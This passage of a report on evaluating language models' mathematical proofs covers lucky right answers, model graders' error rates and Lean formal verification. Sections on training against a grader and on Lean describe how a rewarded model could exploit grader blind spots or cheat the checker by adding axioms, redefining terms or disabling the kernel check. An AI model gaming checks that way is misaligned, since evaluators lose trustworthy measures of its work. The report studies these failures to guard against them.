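The three variables play the same role, so a sensible first try is to make them equal. At *a* = *b* = *c* = 1/2 each root is √2/2, and the total is 3√2/2, or about 2.12, which is the right answer. The trial shows that *C* cannot be any larger, but unequal values might still give a smaller total. Ruling that out is the hard part. The reference solution uses Minkowski's inequality, a general result about sums of lengths, to show that the total is at least √(*x*² + (3 − *x*)²), where *x* = *a* + *b* + *c*. It then shows that this expression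 is never less than 3√2/2. A solver who stopped after the first try gets the same mark as one who completed the proof.

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models on 200 new inequality problems. About half require finding a best constant, and the rest require choosing which of six options correctly relates two expressions. One language model compares the final answer with the answer key, and four others check the working for logical gaps, unjustified rounding, arithmetic mistakes and conclusions drawn from a few examples. A solution must pass all five checks to count as fully correct.

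Grok 3 mini, a model from xAI, gave the right answer 71.5% of the time, but only 6.0% of its solutions were fully correct. On the best-constant problems alone, the figures were 72.9% and 4.2%, so the multiple-choice questions do not account for the drop. OpenAI's o3 got only 37.0% of the answers right, but 21.0% of its solutions passed every check. With these figures, the formula gives a lucky-answer rate of about 70% for Grok 3 mini and 20% for o3.

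Those rates are rough because language models did the checking. But most failures came from logical gaps and from generalizing from examples, and the checkers agreed with people on these in more than 90% of trial cases. The default limit of 10,000 tokens per attempt probably also hurt some models' results. With a higher limit, about 31% of o3's solutions were fully correct.

Larger models found more right answers, but their share of fully correct solutions hardly grew. Raising o1's limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens left its share of fully correct solutions at 8.0%. The comparison across model sizes does not show what training does to any one model, but it does show that right answers can become much more common while valid arguments remain rare.

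### Reading the solutions that got the answer right

Inequalities may be an extreme case. To measure the gap on ordinary contest problems, someone has to read the working behind the answers on an existing answer-checked benchmark. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) did this with 112 MathArena problems from four 2025 contests: the AIME and competitions run by Harvard and MIT, Brown, and Stanford.

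They asked several models for full solutions, asking again if necessary, and kept only those with the right final answer. People who had competed at the IMO, or reached the final stage of their national selection, then marked each solution correct or incorrect. Discarding the wrong answers leaves far fewer solutions to grade and excludes few valid arguments, because α is close to 1 and so nearly every valid argument reaches the right answer. The valid share is then the model's answer score multiplied by the fraction of its right-answer solutions that the graders accepted.

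Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar answer scores, but when a solution also needed a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Dekoninck and colleagues do not say whether these drops are percentage points or fractions of the original score, though they report that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, which narrows the possibilities.

o3's 59.5% is most likely the proportion of all its attempts with both a right answer and a valid proof. A loss of almost 30 percentage points would then imply an answer score of about 88%, and a relative loss of almost 30% would imply about 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 87% on three of the four contests, with scores of 87.5%, 82.5% and 90.0%, according to Balunovic and colleagues. If o3's answer score was similar, both interpretations of the loss are possible, though percentage points fit a little better. If 59.5%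 were instead the proportion of o3's *right* answers that had valid proofs, o3 would have lost 40.5% of its score, or about 35 percentage points, and neither is "almost 30".

The choice between the two readings makes little difference. About 91% or 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers had valid proofs, compared with 67% to 71% of o3's. On either reading, well over half of o3's flawed attempts still ended in the right answer. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have rated the two models equal, although their shares of valid proofs differed by about 20 points.

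When a model is asked again until it gets the right answer, a problem that it solves once in ten tries counts as much as one that it always solves. Right answers to the harder problem are more likely to be lucky, so the proportion of right answers with valid arguments may be somewhat higher over ordinary attempts. The graders did reject more solutions on harder problems, and the most in geometry.

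Incorrect solutions rarely come with a warning. Dekoninck and colleagues analyzed more than 1,700 of them from the whole corpus, which also includes problems that ask for proofs. Only 114 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

On harder problems, slightly older models did much worse. Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators, most of them olympiad medalists or people with doctoral training, read solutions to problems from the IMO shortlist, the candidate problems for the contest. On the problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right one 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was correct. OpenAI's o3-mini gave the right answer 48.3% of the time, and 14.3% of those answers had correct solutions, the highest share of any model. For o1, 30.8% of answers were right, and 12.5% of those had correct solutions.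 The counts were probably small, since 14.3% and 12.5% are one in seven and one in eight, but most right answers on this set had no valid argument behind them.

### Rankings on answers and on proofs

If β were about the same for every model, the models would rank in the same order on answers as on proofs. Luong and colleagues tested many of the same models on IMO-AnswerBench and IMO-ProofBench. The table lists the eight with the highest IMO-AnswerBench scores.

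| Model (2025) | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

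Grok 4 beat o3 by 12 points on answers but came slightly behind it on advanced proofs. The advanced set has 30 problems worth 210 marks, and the percentages work out to 43 marks for o3 and 39 for Grok 4. All of o3's lead comes from the six 2025 USAMO problems, which Luong and colleagues used unaltered. On those, o3 earned 22 marks and Grok 4 earned 10. On the other 24 problems, 18 of them new, Grok 4 led by 29 marks to 21. The advanced set is therefore weak evidence of a reversal. It is safer to conclude that Grok 4's clear lead on answers did not carry over to proofs, since it was also 17 marks behind o3 on the basic set.

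DeepSeek-R1 and o3 had almost identical answer scores, but o3 scored nearly twice as high on the basic proofs and more than five times as high on the advanced ones. o4-mini scored slightly above GPT-5 on answers but far below it on both sets of proofs. However, the model with the best answer score also wrote the best proofs by a wide margin.

None of these figures can go into the formula for *A*, because the problems differ. IMO-AnswerBench includes easier questions than the advanced proof set, so Grok 4's fall from 73.1% to 18.6% reflects both harder problems and the need to write proofs. The proof scores also include partial credit. Comparing ranks avoids some of this, since every model was tested on both sets, but a model that does poorly on very hard problems would rank lower on the proof set even if all its right answers came from valid arguments.

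The results for o3 are also hard to reconcile across studies. It produced many more invalid proofs than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MathArena contests, but it matched Gemini on IMO-ProofBench and was the most rigorous model that Sheng and colleagues tested. This may be because o3 skipped steps when a question seemed to need only a number. A model's gap between correct answers and valid proofs on one test was a poor guide to its gap on another.

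### When answers are a fair proxy

Developers have since replaced all of these 2025 models, and newer evidence suggests that the gap narrows as models get stronger. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on short proofs in formal logic, written in a notation simple enough to explain in a prompt. In one task, the model must decide whether a proof is correct and, if it judges it incorrect, identify the first error.

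Half of the 300 proofs are correct, so a model that only guessed would be right half the time. The models gave right verdicts much more often than they could justify them, but the gap "shrinks for the best and largest models". Arkoudas and Batzoglou think this is because those models rely less on superficial patterns. They contrast their result with a 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning grew with model size.

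A yes-or-no verdict on a logic proof has little in common with the answer to an olympiad problem, so this is only indirect evidence about mathematics. A high answer score also did not guarantee good proofs in the same study. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that o4-mini, which had reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, scored only 6% on one of their proof-writing tasks, compared with 22% for o3.

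*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measurement, from physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 multi-step physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 24 had a right answer and at least one false step, and 83 had a wrong answer. The valid share was about 55%. The lucky-answer rate was about 22%, since 24 of the 107 solutions outside the valid share had a right answer. Of all the right answers, 84% were reached without a false step.

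The 84% figure depends on what counted as an error. Omitted justifications did not count, so someone who wanted complete proofs would have accepted fewer solutions. False statements counted even if the solution never used them, which tends to lower the figure. The lucky answers were also difficult to spot, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. Even so, more than four in five of these recent models' right answers to hard questions held up. The 84% cannot establish a trend when compared with o3's 67% to 71%, because the subject and the rules differ.

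*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their right answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the figure was still 44% to 63%. These results suggest that a right answer from a small model is not as good as a correct solution, even on problems this easy. Mahdavi and colleagues had suggested that the two are equivalent on sets as easy as GSM8K, which may be true for strong models. The exact percentages depend on the study's threshold for flawed reasoning, a quality score below 0.8.

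For a strong recent model, a large rise in score on problems that are hard to answer without solving them is good evidence that the model is producing more valid arguments. Suppose readers know that at least 90% of the model's right answers have valid arguments behind them, both before and after training. If the score rises from 55% to 70%, the share of problems answered correctly with a valid argument was at most 55% and is now at least 63%, so it must have gone up. If the score rises from 90% to 93%, that share was at most 90% and is now at least 84%, so it may have fallen. The small gains that developers now report near the top of the scale are therefore the weakest evidence of more valid arguments.

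A correct final answer is much weaker evidence of a valid proof on problems that ask for a best value or for all the solutions, because the answer is often easy to guess and most of the difficulty is in proving it. Comparing models from different developers by their final answers is also risky, as the tie between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed. Two versions of one model are more likely to reach correct answers without a valid proof at similar rates, but training could have changed the rate.

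A developer can check by reading a sample. In the example with scores of 55% and 70%, suppose experts read 100 right answers from each version of the model. Multiplying the fraction they accept by the version's score gives an estimate of *p* for that version. Ignoring uncertainty in the scores, the estimated change in *p* would have a 95% range of about ±7 or 8 points, precise enough to tell a 20-point rise from none. At ten minutes a solution, the reading would take about 33 hours. Using a language model instead would cost much less, but models often accept bad working that ends in the right answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in solutions that ended in the right answer. Claude Fable 5 still gave full marks to 16.6% of these flawed solutions, and GPT-5 to 48.4%.

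## How written proofs are graded and how far the grades can be trusted

A lucky guess earns little or no credit on a proof-graded benchmark, but grading is harder because the grader has to follow a long argument and notice if a step fails. Graders sometimes accept flawed proofs and reject valid ones. If the rate of either error changes after a model is trained, the model's score can rise even though its proofs are no better.

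### How a proof becomes a mark

A grader usually has the problem, the model's solution, a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigns points to each part of the proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the scheme for the second problem of the 2025 USAMO. The problem concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* that has no repeated roots and is not zero at *x* = 0. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every polynomial *a*ₖ*x*ᵏ + … + *a*₀ with real coefficients that divides *P* has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that *P* has a root that is not real. The reference solution is a proof by contradiction that starts from the assumption that all the roots are real.

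| Step | Marks |
|---|---|
| Show that it is enough to consider *n* = *k* + 1 | 1 |
| Leave out one root at a time, which gives *n* polynomials. Each has a zero coefficient, but only *n* − 2 positions are possible, so two of them share a position | 2 |
| Deduce that the polynomial without either of those two roots has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have roots that are all real and different | 2 |

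A solution that stops after the second step gets at most 3 marks, and one with a flawed final step gets at most 5. Checking particular examples earns no marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the grading schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. The graders used the schemes as a guide, since a valid proof may take a different approach.

IMO-ProofBench works in much the same way. It has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The basic ones are mostly reworded existing problems and go up to the level of a medium IMO problem. The advanced ones form five complete IMO-style papers, with questions as hard as the hardest at the IMO. Luong and colleagues give 7 marks for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial partial progress and 0 for anything less. Human experts may also use the marks in between. The jump from 1 to 6 reflects olympiad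 practice, where most solutions get either 0 to 2 marks or 5 to 7.

Because graders give partial credit, the percentage of marks earned differs from the percentage of proofs that are valid. With 7 marks per problem, a model that earns 1 mark on each of 30 problems scores 14% with no valid proofs, while a model that proves three completely and earns nothing on the rest scores only 10%. To judge whether training produced more valid arguments, readers should therefore check both the total marks and the number of solutions that earned 6 or 7.

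### From the 2025 USAMO to the 2026 olympiads

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention to proofs with its results on the 2025 USAMO. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so most of the models could not have seen them. Each model attempted all six problems four times. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the attempts, two working independently on each problem. The USAMO organizers do not publish a marking scheme, so the team wrote its own from solutions it found on mathematics forums and checked.

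None of the eleven models scored more than 30%. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with 12.6 marks out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models all scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Many of these models were doing well on the AIME at the time.

For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first serious mistake. Most often it was a failure of logic, such as a step that didn't follow or a crucial claim that the model dismissed as trivial. Other solutions relied on an unproven assumption or followed an approach that could not work, often the same one in all four attempts. Calculation errors were less common. Petrov and colleagues also noticed habits that they attribute to training that rewards correct final answers. Many models boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only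 for a proof. On a problem whose solution is all even numbers, the model QwQ found the correct solution but then boxed the single number 2.

The advanced half of IMO-ProofBench includes the same six problems. Luong and colleagues had different experts grade one solution from each model, and some of their results are very different from the earlier ones.

| Model (2025) | Petrov and colleagues, average of four attempts | Luong and colleagues, one attempt |
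|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 out of 42 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 14 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 10 |

DeepSeek-R1 earned full marks on Problem 1 in all four attempts in one study and no marks on any problem in the other. Luck in a single attempt, different settings and different graders could all have contributed, but the published scores don't show how much each did. A six-problem contest is a weak basis for comparing two models. Petrov and colleagues could statistically separate the top four models from most of the others but could not rank those four.

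Such contests can still show large changes. On the 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. A panel of language models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. For the 2026 IMO, Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* reports scores of 42 out of 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Claude Fable 5. Cline, a software company, took the best of several attempts at each problem and used a language model as the judge, so these two scores are more generous than an ordinary average. The problems also differ from year to year, but no plausible difference in grading or difficulty would account for a rise from 30% to 98%. The best models can now write proofs that almost no model could write in early 2025.

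### How often human graders agree

To test a grader, evaluators compare its marks with those of human experts, who also make mistakes. Thirteen judges marked the 5,062 solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, which Dekoninck and colleagues used to measure the gap between right answers and valid proofs. About a tenth of the solutions had two judges each, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of these.

Let *e* be the chance that one judge gives the wrong verdict. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

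0.904 = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²,

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

This calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. But some errors are easy for anyone to overlook, and when both judges miss the same one, their mistakes don't show up as a disagreement. The judges could also decline to grade a solution they found too convoluted. The true error rate is therefore probably somewhat above 5%, particularly for the most confusing proofs.

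Graders agree less often on an exact mark than on a simple verdict. In the study by Ma and colleagues, pairs of experts came within one mark of each other on 87.5% of the solutions graded by more than one expert. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, each meant to cost a certain number of marks. Two annotators gave the same mark on 58% of the resulting 48 solutions and came within one mark on 85%. Differences of one mark largely cancel out over hundreds of proofs, but on a six-problem contest a single mark is worth 2.4 percentage points.

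### Model graders, on average and on single proofs

Developers want language models to do most of this marking. Dekoninck and colleagues tested several on 292 proofs from their corpus. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority decided. Two human graders agree with each other about as often. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human verdict only 61.4% of the time. A grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, because only 36% of the proofs were correct.

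Assigning marks from 0 to 7 is harder. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade solutions to the 2025 USAMO, giving them the marking schemes, a correct solution and an example of graded work. Two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, greatly inflated the marks. The human judges gave QwQ an average of 1.2 marks out of 42, but o3-mini gave it 23.8, its highest total for any model. The third grader, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks, but it gave solutions by OpenAI models 41.3% more marks, according to a statistical test.

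Later graders have much better reported results. Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a reference solution, specific guidelines and the solution to grade. Across 14 public models, its average marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the advanced half, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

A correlation this high is compatible with large errors on individual proofs. Suppose the grader is typically 2 marks away from the expert, too high about as often as too low. Over 30 proofs most of these errors cancel, and a model's average is off by about 2/√30, or 0.37 marks, about 5% of the 7 available. The experts' scores for the 14 models on the advanced half ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. An error of 5 points is small compared with that spread, so the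 correlation would still be about 0.95.

If the models' scores were half as spread out, the same errors would lower the correlation to about 0.85. This may be why ProofAutoGrader reached only 0.87 on 170 of Google's internal systems, which were perhaps closer in ability. Checkpoints from a single training run are often closer still. A correlation measured on a mixture of weak and strong models is therefore weak evidence of whether a grader can distinguish one checkpoint from the next. Correlation is also unaffected by any error that shifts all models' scores equally, such as an extra mark on every proof.

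Some of ProofAutoGrader's errors were serious. It missed an invalid inference in one solution, which had shown that a quantity *A* was at least as large as both *B* and *C* and concluded that *B* was at least as large as *C*. It also rejected an unusual geometry proof that the human expert gave 6 out of 7. The proof's main lemma left out a condition, but the lemma was easy to prove once the condition was added.

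To measure such errors directly, Luong and colleagues created IMO-GradingBench from 1,000 human-graded solutions. The grader sees only the problem and the solution, and labels the solution correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four categories are about equal in size, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. This result differs from ProofAutoGrader's partly because it measures grades on single proofs instead of averages, and partly because the grader has no reference solutions or guidelines.

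Ma and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and marking scheme help a model grade proofs. Their benchmark, ProofBench, has 435 model-written solutions to 145 problems from six competitions. Their best grader took the median of five o3 runs with both aids and was off by an average of 0.93 marks. Without the aids, o3 gave an average of 1.7 marks too many to weak proofs, those that experts had marked 0 to 2. It also gave strong proofs lower marks than it did with the aids. A grader that narrows the gap between weak and strong proofs in this way understates real improvement.

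By contrast, giving graders a correct solution made little difference to the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus. This is probably because a grader can often find an error by reading the proof alone, whereas partial credit depends on how far an unfinished proof has got, which is hard to judge without knowing what remains.

These results are mostly for models from 2025, but there is more recent evidence that detailed marking remains difficult. In 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their planted errors, and none agreed with the human marks as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. Planted errors may be harder to catch than a model's own, because the surrounding text comes from a correct proof.

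### What a lenient grader does to the score

To see how grading errors affect a benchmark score, suppose that a grader either accepts or rejects each proof. As before, *p* is the valid share. Let *s* be the fraction of valid proofs that the grader accepts, and *f* the fraction of flawed ones that it also accepts. The observed score is then

*G* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model writes valid proofs in 40% of its attempts, and a grader accepts 95% of valid proofs and 10% of flawed ones. The second rate is the false-acceptance rate, *f*. The score is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.44, or 44%. If *f* rises to 25% and nothing else changes, the score becomes 0.38 + 0.15 = 0.53, or 53%. The model appears to have improved by 9 points, although it writes no more valid proofs than before. A rise in the lucky-answer rate β inflates the score on an answer-checked test in the same way.

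If *s* and *f* stay the same, the score again understates a real gain, because it goes up by only (*s* − *f*) times the rise in *p*.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values. Experts with doctoral-level training judged 888 model-written proofs of university mathematics, and eleven models then judged the same proofs. The last two columns of this table show the formula's results for four of these models.

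| Grader | Valid proofs accepted (*s*) | Flawed proofs accepted (*f*) | Score if *p* = 40% | Score if *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 48% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 49% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 68% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 76% | 83% |

If the share of valid proofs rose by 20 points, the score would rise by about 10 points with GPT-5.5 as the grader and 7 with Claude Opus 4.8. Switching between these graders would change the score by 25 points or more, even with no training. The graders' error rates are probably higher here than on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that a model had judged inconsistently across repeated attempts.

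A grader can also get the overall pass rate right if the flawed proofs it accepts offset the valid ones it rejects. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model graders with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%, but it accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones. Putting those rates into the formula gives the reported 72.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false-acceptance rate of the seven, at 38.0%, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of the flawed proofs.

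Several graders were much too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where the human experts accepted steps that any specialist would fill in. A benchmark with more combinatorics would therefore raise a model's score even if its proofs were no better. More demanding instructions did little to help. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under a general marking scheme and 0.67 under a stricter one.

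### Training against a grader

A model trained with rewards for its proofs also learns from the grader's mistakes. SU-01 learned partly from a grader's verdicts, as did QED-Nano, a small model trained to write olympiad proofs. In the example above, with *f* at 25%, the grader accepts 53 of every 100 attempts, and 15 of those 53 are flawed, so more than a quarter of the rewarded proofs reinforce errors.

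Training makes rewarded attempts more likely, including flawed ones whose errors the grader tends to miss. The model can then make more errors of that kind and fewer of the kinds the grader catches. This raises *f* even though the grader hasn't changed, because *f* also depends on the proofs being graded. If the benchmark uses the same grader, or one built from a similar model, the benchmark score will rise too.

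Two studies found weaknesses in graders that a model might learn to exploit. Ma and colleagues looked at cases where their best grader's mark was far from the human mark. The grader had sometimes rewarded solutions for following the structure of the marking scheme or for using sophisticated methods, even though a central claim was false. Gonzalez and colleagues found that two of their seven graders gave somewhat higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.16. Neither study trained a model against these graders, so they don't show whether training would exploit these weaknesses.

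Asking the same grader repeatedly helps only a little. Kong and colleagues trained a grader on experts' judgments and tested a rule that accepts a proof only if the grader judges it correct in all eight readings. On 94 proofs that the grader had not trained on, the rule cut the acceptance of flawed proofs from 23.0% to 15.0%, while the acceptance of valid ones fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If each reading had an independent 23% chance of missing an error, all eight would almost never miss the same error. The remaining 15% shows that this grader misses some errors nearly every time, and training could reinforce those errors.

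A grader from a different developer that wasn't used in training gives better protection because it is less likely to miss the same errors. It also avoids the possible problem of a grader favoring models from its own family, for which the evidence is mixed. Besides o4-mini's preference for OpenAI solutions, Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average, while o3 marked its own slightly too low. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for the same family after adjusting for proof quality and grader strictness. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 gave the right verdict on only 76.9% of its own proofs and was more accurate on those of every other model tested.

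Graders built on different models may still share weaknesses. In *AdvancedMathBench*, the flaws that GPT-5.5 and a much smaller model missed were mostly of the same broad types: false or unjustified steps and incomplete arguments. A rise in scores from two unrelated graders is better evidence of a training gain than a rise from one, but people should still check a sample.

The sample has to include rejected proofs. Experts can read some of each kind and estimate

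*p* = *G* × (fraction of accepted proofs that are valid) + (1 − *G*) × (fraction of rejected proofs that are valid).

Suppose training raises the share of a model's proofs that the grader accepts from 44% to 53%. Experts then find that 72% of the newly trained model's accepted proofs and 4% of its rejected ones are valid, so about 40% of all its proofs are valid (0.53 × 0.72 + 0.47 × 0.04). If 40% were also valid before training, the whole 9-point gain came from a change in the grader's errors. As with right answers, the experts need to read samples from both versions of the model.

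**Blind grading.** Human graders can be biased too, especially if they know which proofs came from the new model. The simplest precaution is to mix the old and new models' proofs and remove the labels. Petrov and colleagues did this for the models in their first round, but grading was not fully blind for the five models added later, which include the four highest scorers. The *Beyond Benchmarks* team submitted a model's solutions to the official jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for university students. That jury did not know that a model had written the solutions, though the Putnam competition's jury did.

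Human judges should also be independent of any model grader being tested. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus normally saw a list of possible errors generated by o4-mini, and they said these lists made them faster and more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues removed the lists in experiments where o4-mini also chose which proofs to submit, so that it would not influence both the selection and the grading.

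### Strict graders and terse proofs

A low mark can mean that the model didn't know how to prove the result, or that it knew but left too much out. As a grader in *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often objected to omissions that mathematicians normally allow, equivalent statements, or harmless notation. With this grader, a model could gain marks just by writing out every routine step.

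The grader's strictness also affects the scores in *AdvancedMathBench* itself. The trained grader accepted 64.5% of GPT-5.5's proofs on 200 undergraduate problems and 48.9% on 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (*G* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), so with the grader's measured rates of *s* = 79.4% and *f* = 15.0%, the valid shares would be about 77% and 53%. These corrections are rough because the rates come from only 94 proofs chosen to be difficult, but they suggest that the grader accounts for part of the gap between these scores and GPT-5.5's 98% on the USAMO.

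There is no universal rule for how much detail a proof needs. Dekoninck and colleagues listed the omissions their judges should accept so that they wouldn't mark too harshly. The graders for First Proof passed solutions with minor, easily repaired flaws, as many journals do, and Scientific American reported that some solutions were borderline. Kong and colleagues had their experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or an extra line of justification would fix. A developer with both counts can see whether training reduced the number of broken arguments or mainly improved the writing.

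Short proofs can also have real gaps. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, asked 11 models to write more concisely. A mild request lowered the median model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and a stronger one by 10.9, mainly because models skipped important steps or stated them without proof. Only the prompt changed, so the lower scores don't show weaker mathematical ability. But a reader who has only the shortened proof cannot tell whether the model could have filled the gap.

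When a proof omits a step, an evaluator can ask the model to justify it. If the model can do so without changing its approach, the original problem was probably presentation. It also helps to ask for the same level of detail before and after training, and to check whether the gain remains when both versions of the model have to write a full proof.

A proof that earns full marks may still read poorly. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* compares correct solutions to 382 competition problems on qualities such as brevity, reliance on heavy calculation and how easy the ideas are to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions averaged 3.5 times the necessary length. On most of these qualities, the models' rankings correlated only weakly with their accuracy rankings, between 0.2 and 0.4. When the comparison included incorrect solutions, some weaker models did much better, because a wrong proof can be very short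 and simple.

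## Proofs checked by a computer

Graders have to judge how much detail a written proof needs, and they differ. Lean applies fixed rules and accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps, the axioms, or theorems already in its library. It therefore rejects a proof with even a small gap, whether or not a grader would have noticed it.

### How Lean checks a proof

The 1959 olympiad problem about the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) has a three-line solution in Lean:

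```lean
theorem lowest_terms (n : ℤ) : IsCoprime (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) := by
  refine ⟨-2, 3, ?_⟩
  ring
```

The first line states formally that for every integer *n*, the top and bottom of the fraction are coprime. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines this to mean that some multiple of one plus some multiple of the other equals 1. The next two lines are tactics, which are instructions for reducing what remains to be proved. `refine` supplies the multipliers −2 and 3, leaving the equation −2(21*n* + 4) + 3(14*n* + 3) = 1. `ring` proves equations that hold by ordinary algebra. If the multipliers were −2 and 2, the equation would be false and `ring` would report an error.

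A tactic builds a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic language. Tactics can be complicated programs and can have bugs, but a small program called the kernel checks each finished term against the statement and rejects bad ones. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel, not the code that found the proof.

A model rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to get around the check by adding the desired result as an axiom, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switching off the kernel check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, guard against this with Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. In *Announcing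 FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs but expects them to let a false proof through very rarely.

When Lean checks the proofs, the false-acceptance rate *f* in the earlier formula for a grader's score, *G* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), is almost zero. The fraction of valid proofs accepted, *s*, is close to 1, because Lean rejects a valid proof only if checking it takes too long. The score is therefore almost exactly the share of attempts that contain a valid Lean proof. A model gets no credit for guessing the right answer, because it must also prove that the answer is right.

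### Statements, the library and skill in Lean

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and the equation *n* − 5 = 0 has six solutions, from 0 to 5. A careless translation can make a true claim false or a hard one easy. No model can earn the mark for a false statement unless the test also accepts disproofs. A statement that is too easy inflates scores, and a model could learn to exploit such statements during training.

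PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, translated into Lean by hand. Announcing the benchmark on a Lean forum, Tsoukalas (2024) warned that some translations were probably wrong despite cross-checking. Two years later, Logical Intelligence reported in *Aleph prover* (2026) that its system had found 28 formal statements, about 4% of the total, that did not match the English. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections.

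Formal statements also have to be checked against the original problems when the mathematics is new. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on open problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Reading a statement takes far less work than checking a proof, but it still requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

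Mathlib also limits what a formal test can cover. A prose proof can cite a known theorem, but in a formal proof, the model has to prove any theorem that Mathlib lacks from what is already there. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane, was 18 pages of prose. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument uses a deep result that Mathlib did not yet include.

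Translating a known proof into Lean is a skill in its own right. Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, tests this skill by favoring hard problems that already have solutions in prose. On other formal benchmarks, a model gets the same score whether it failed to find the argument or found it but couldn't write it in Lean.

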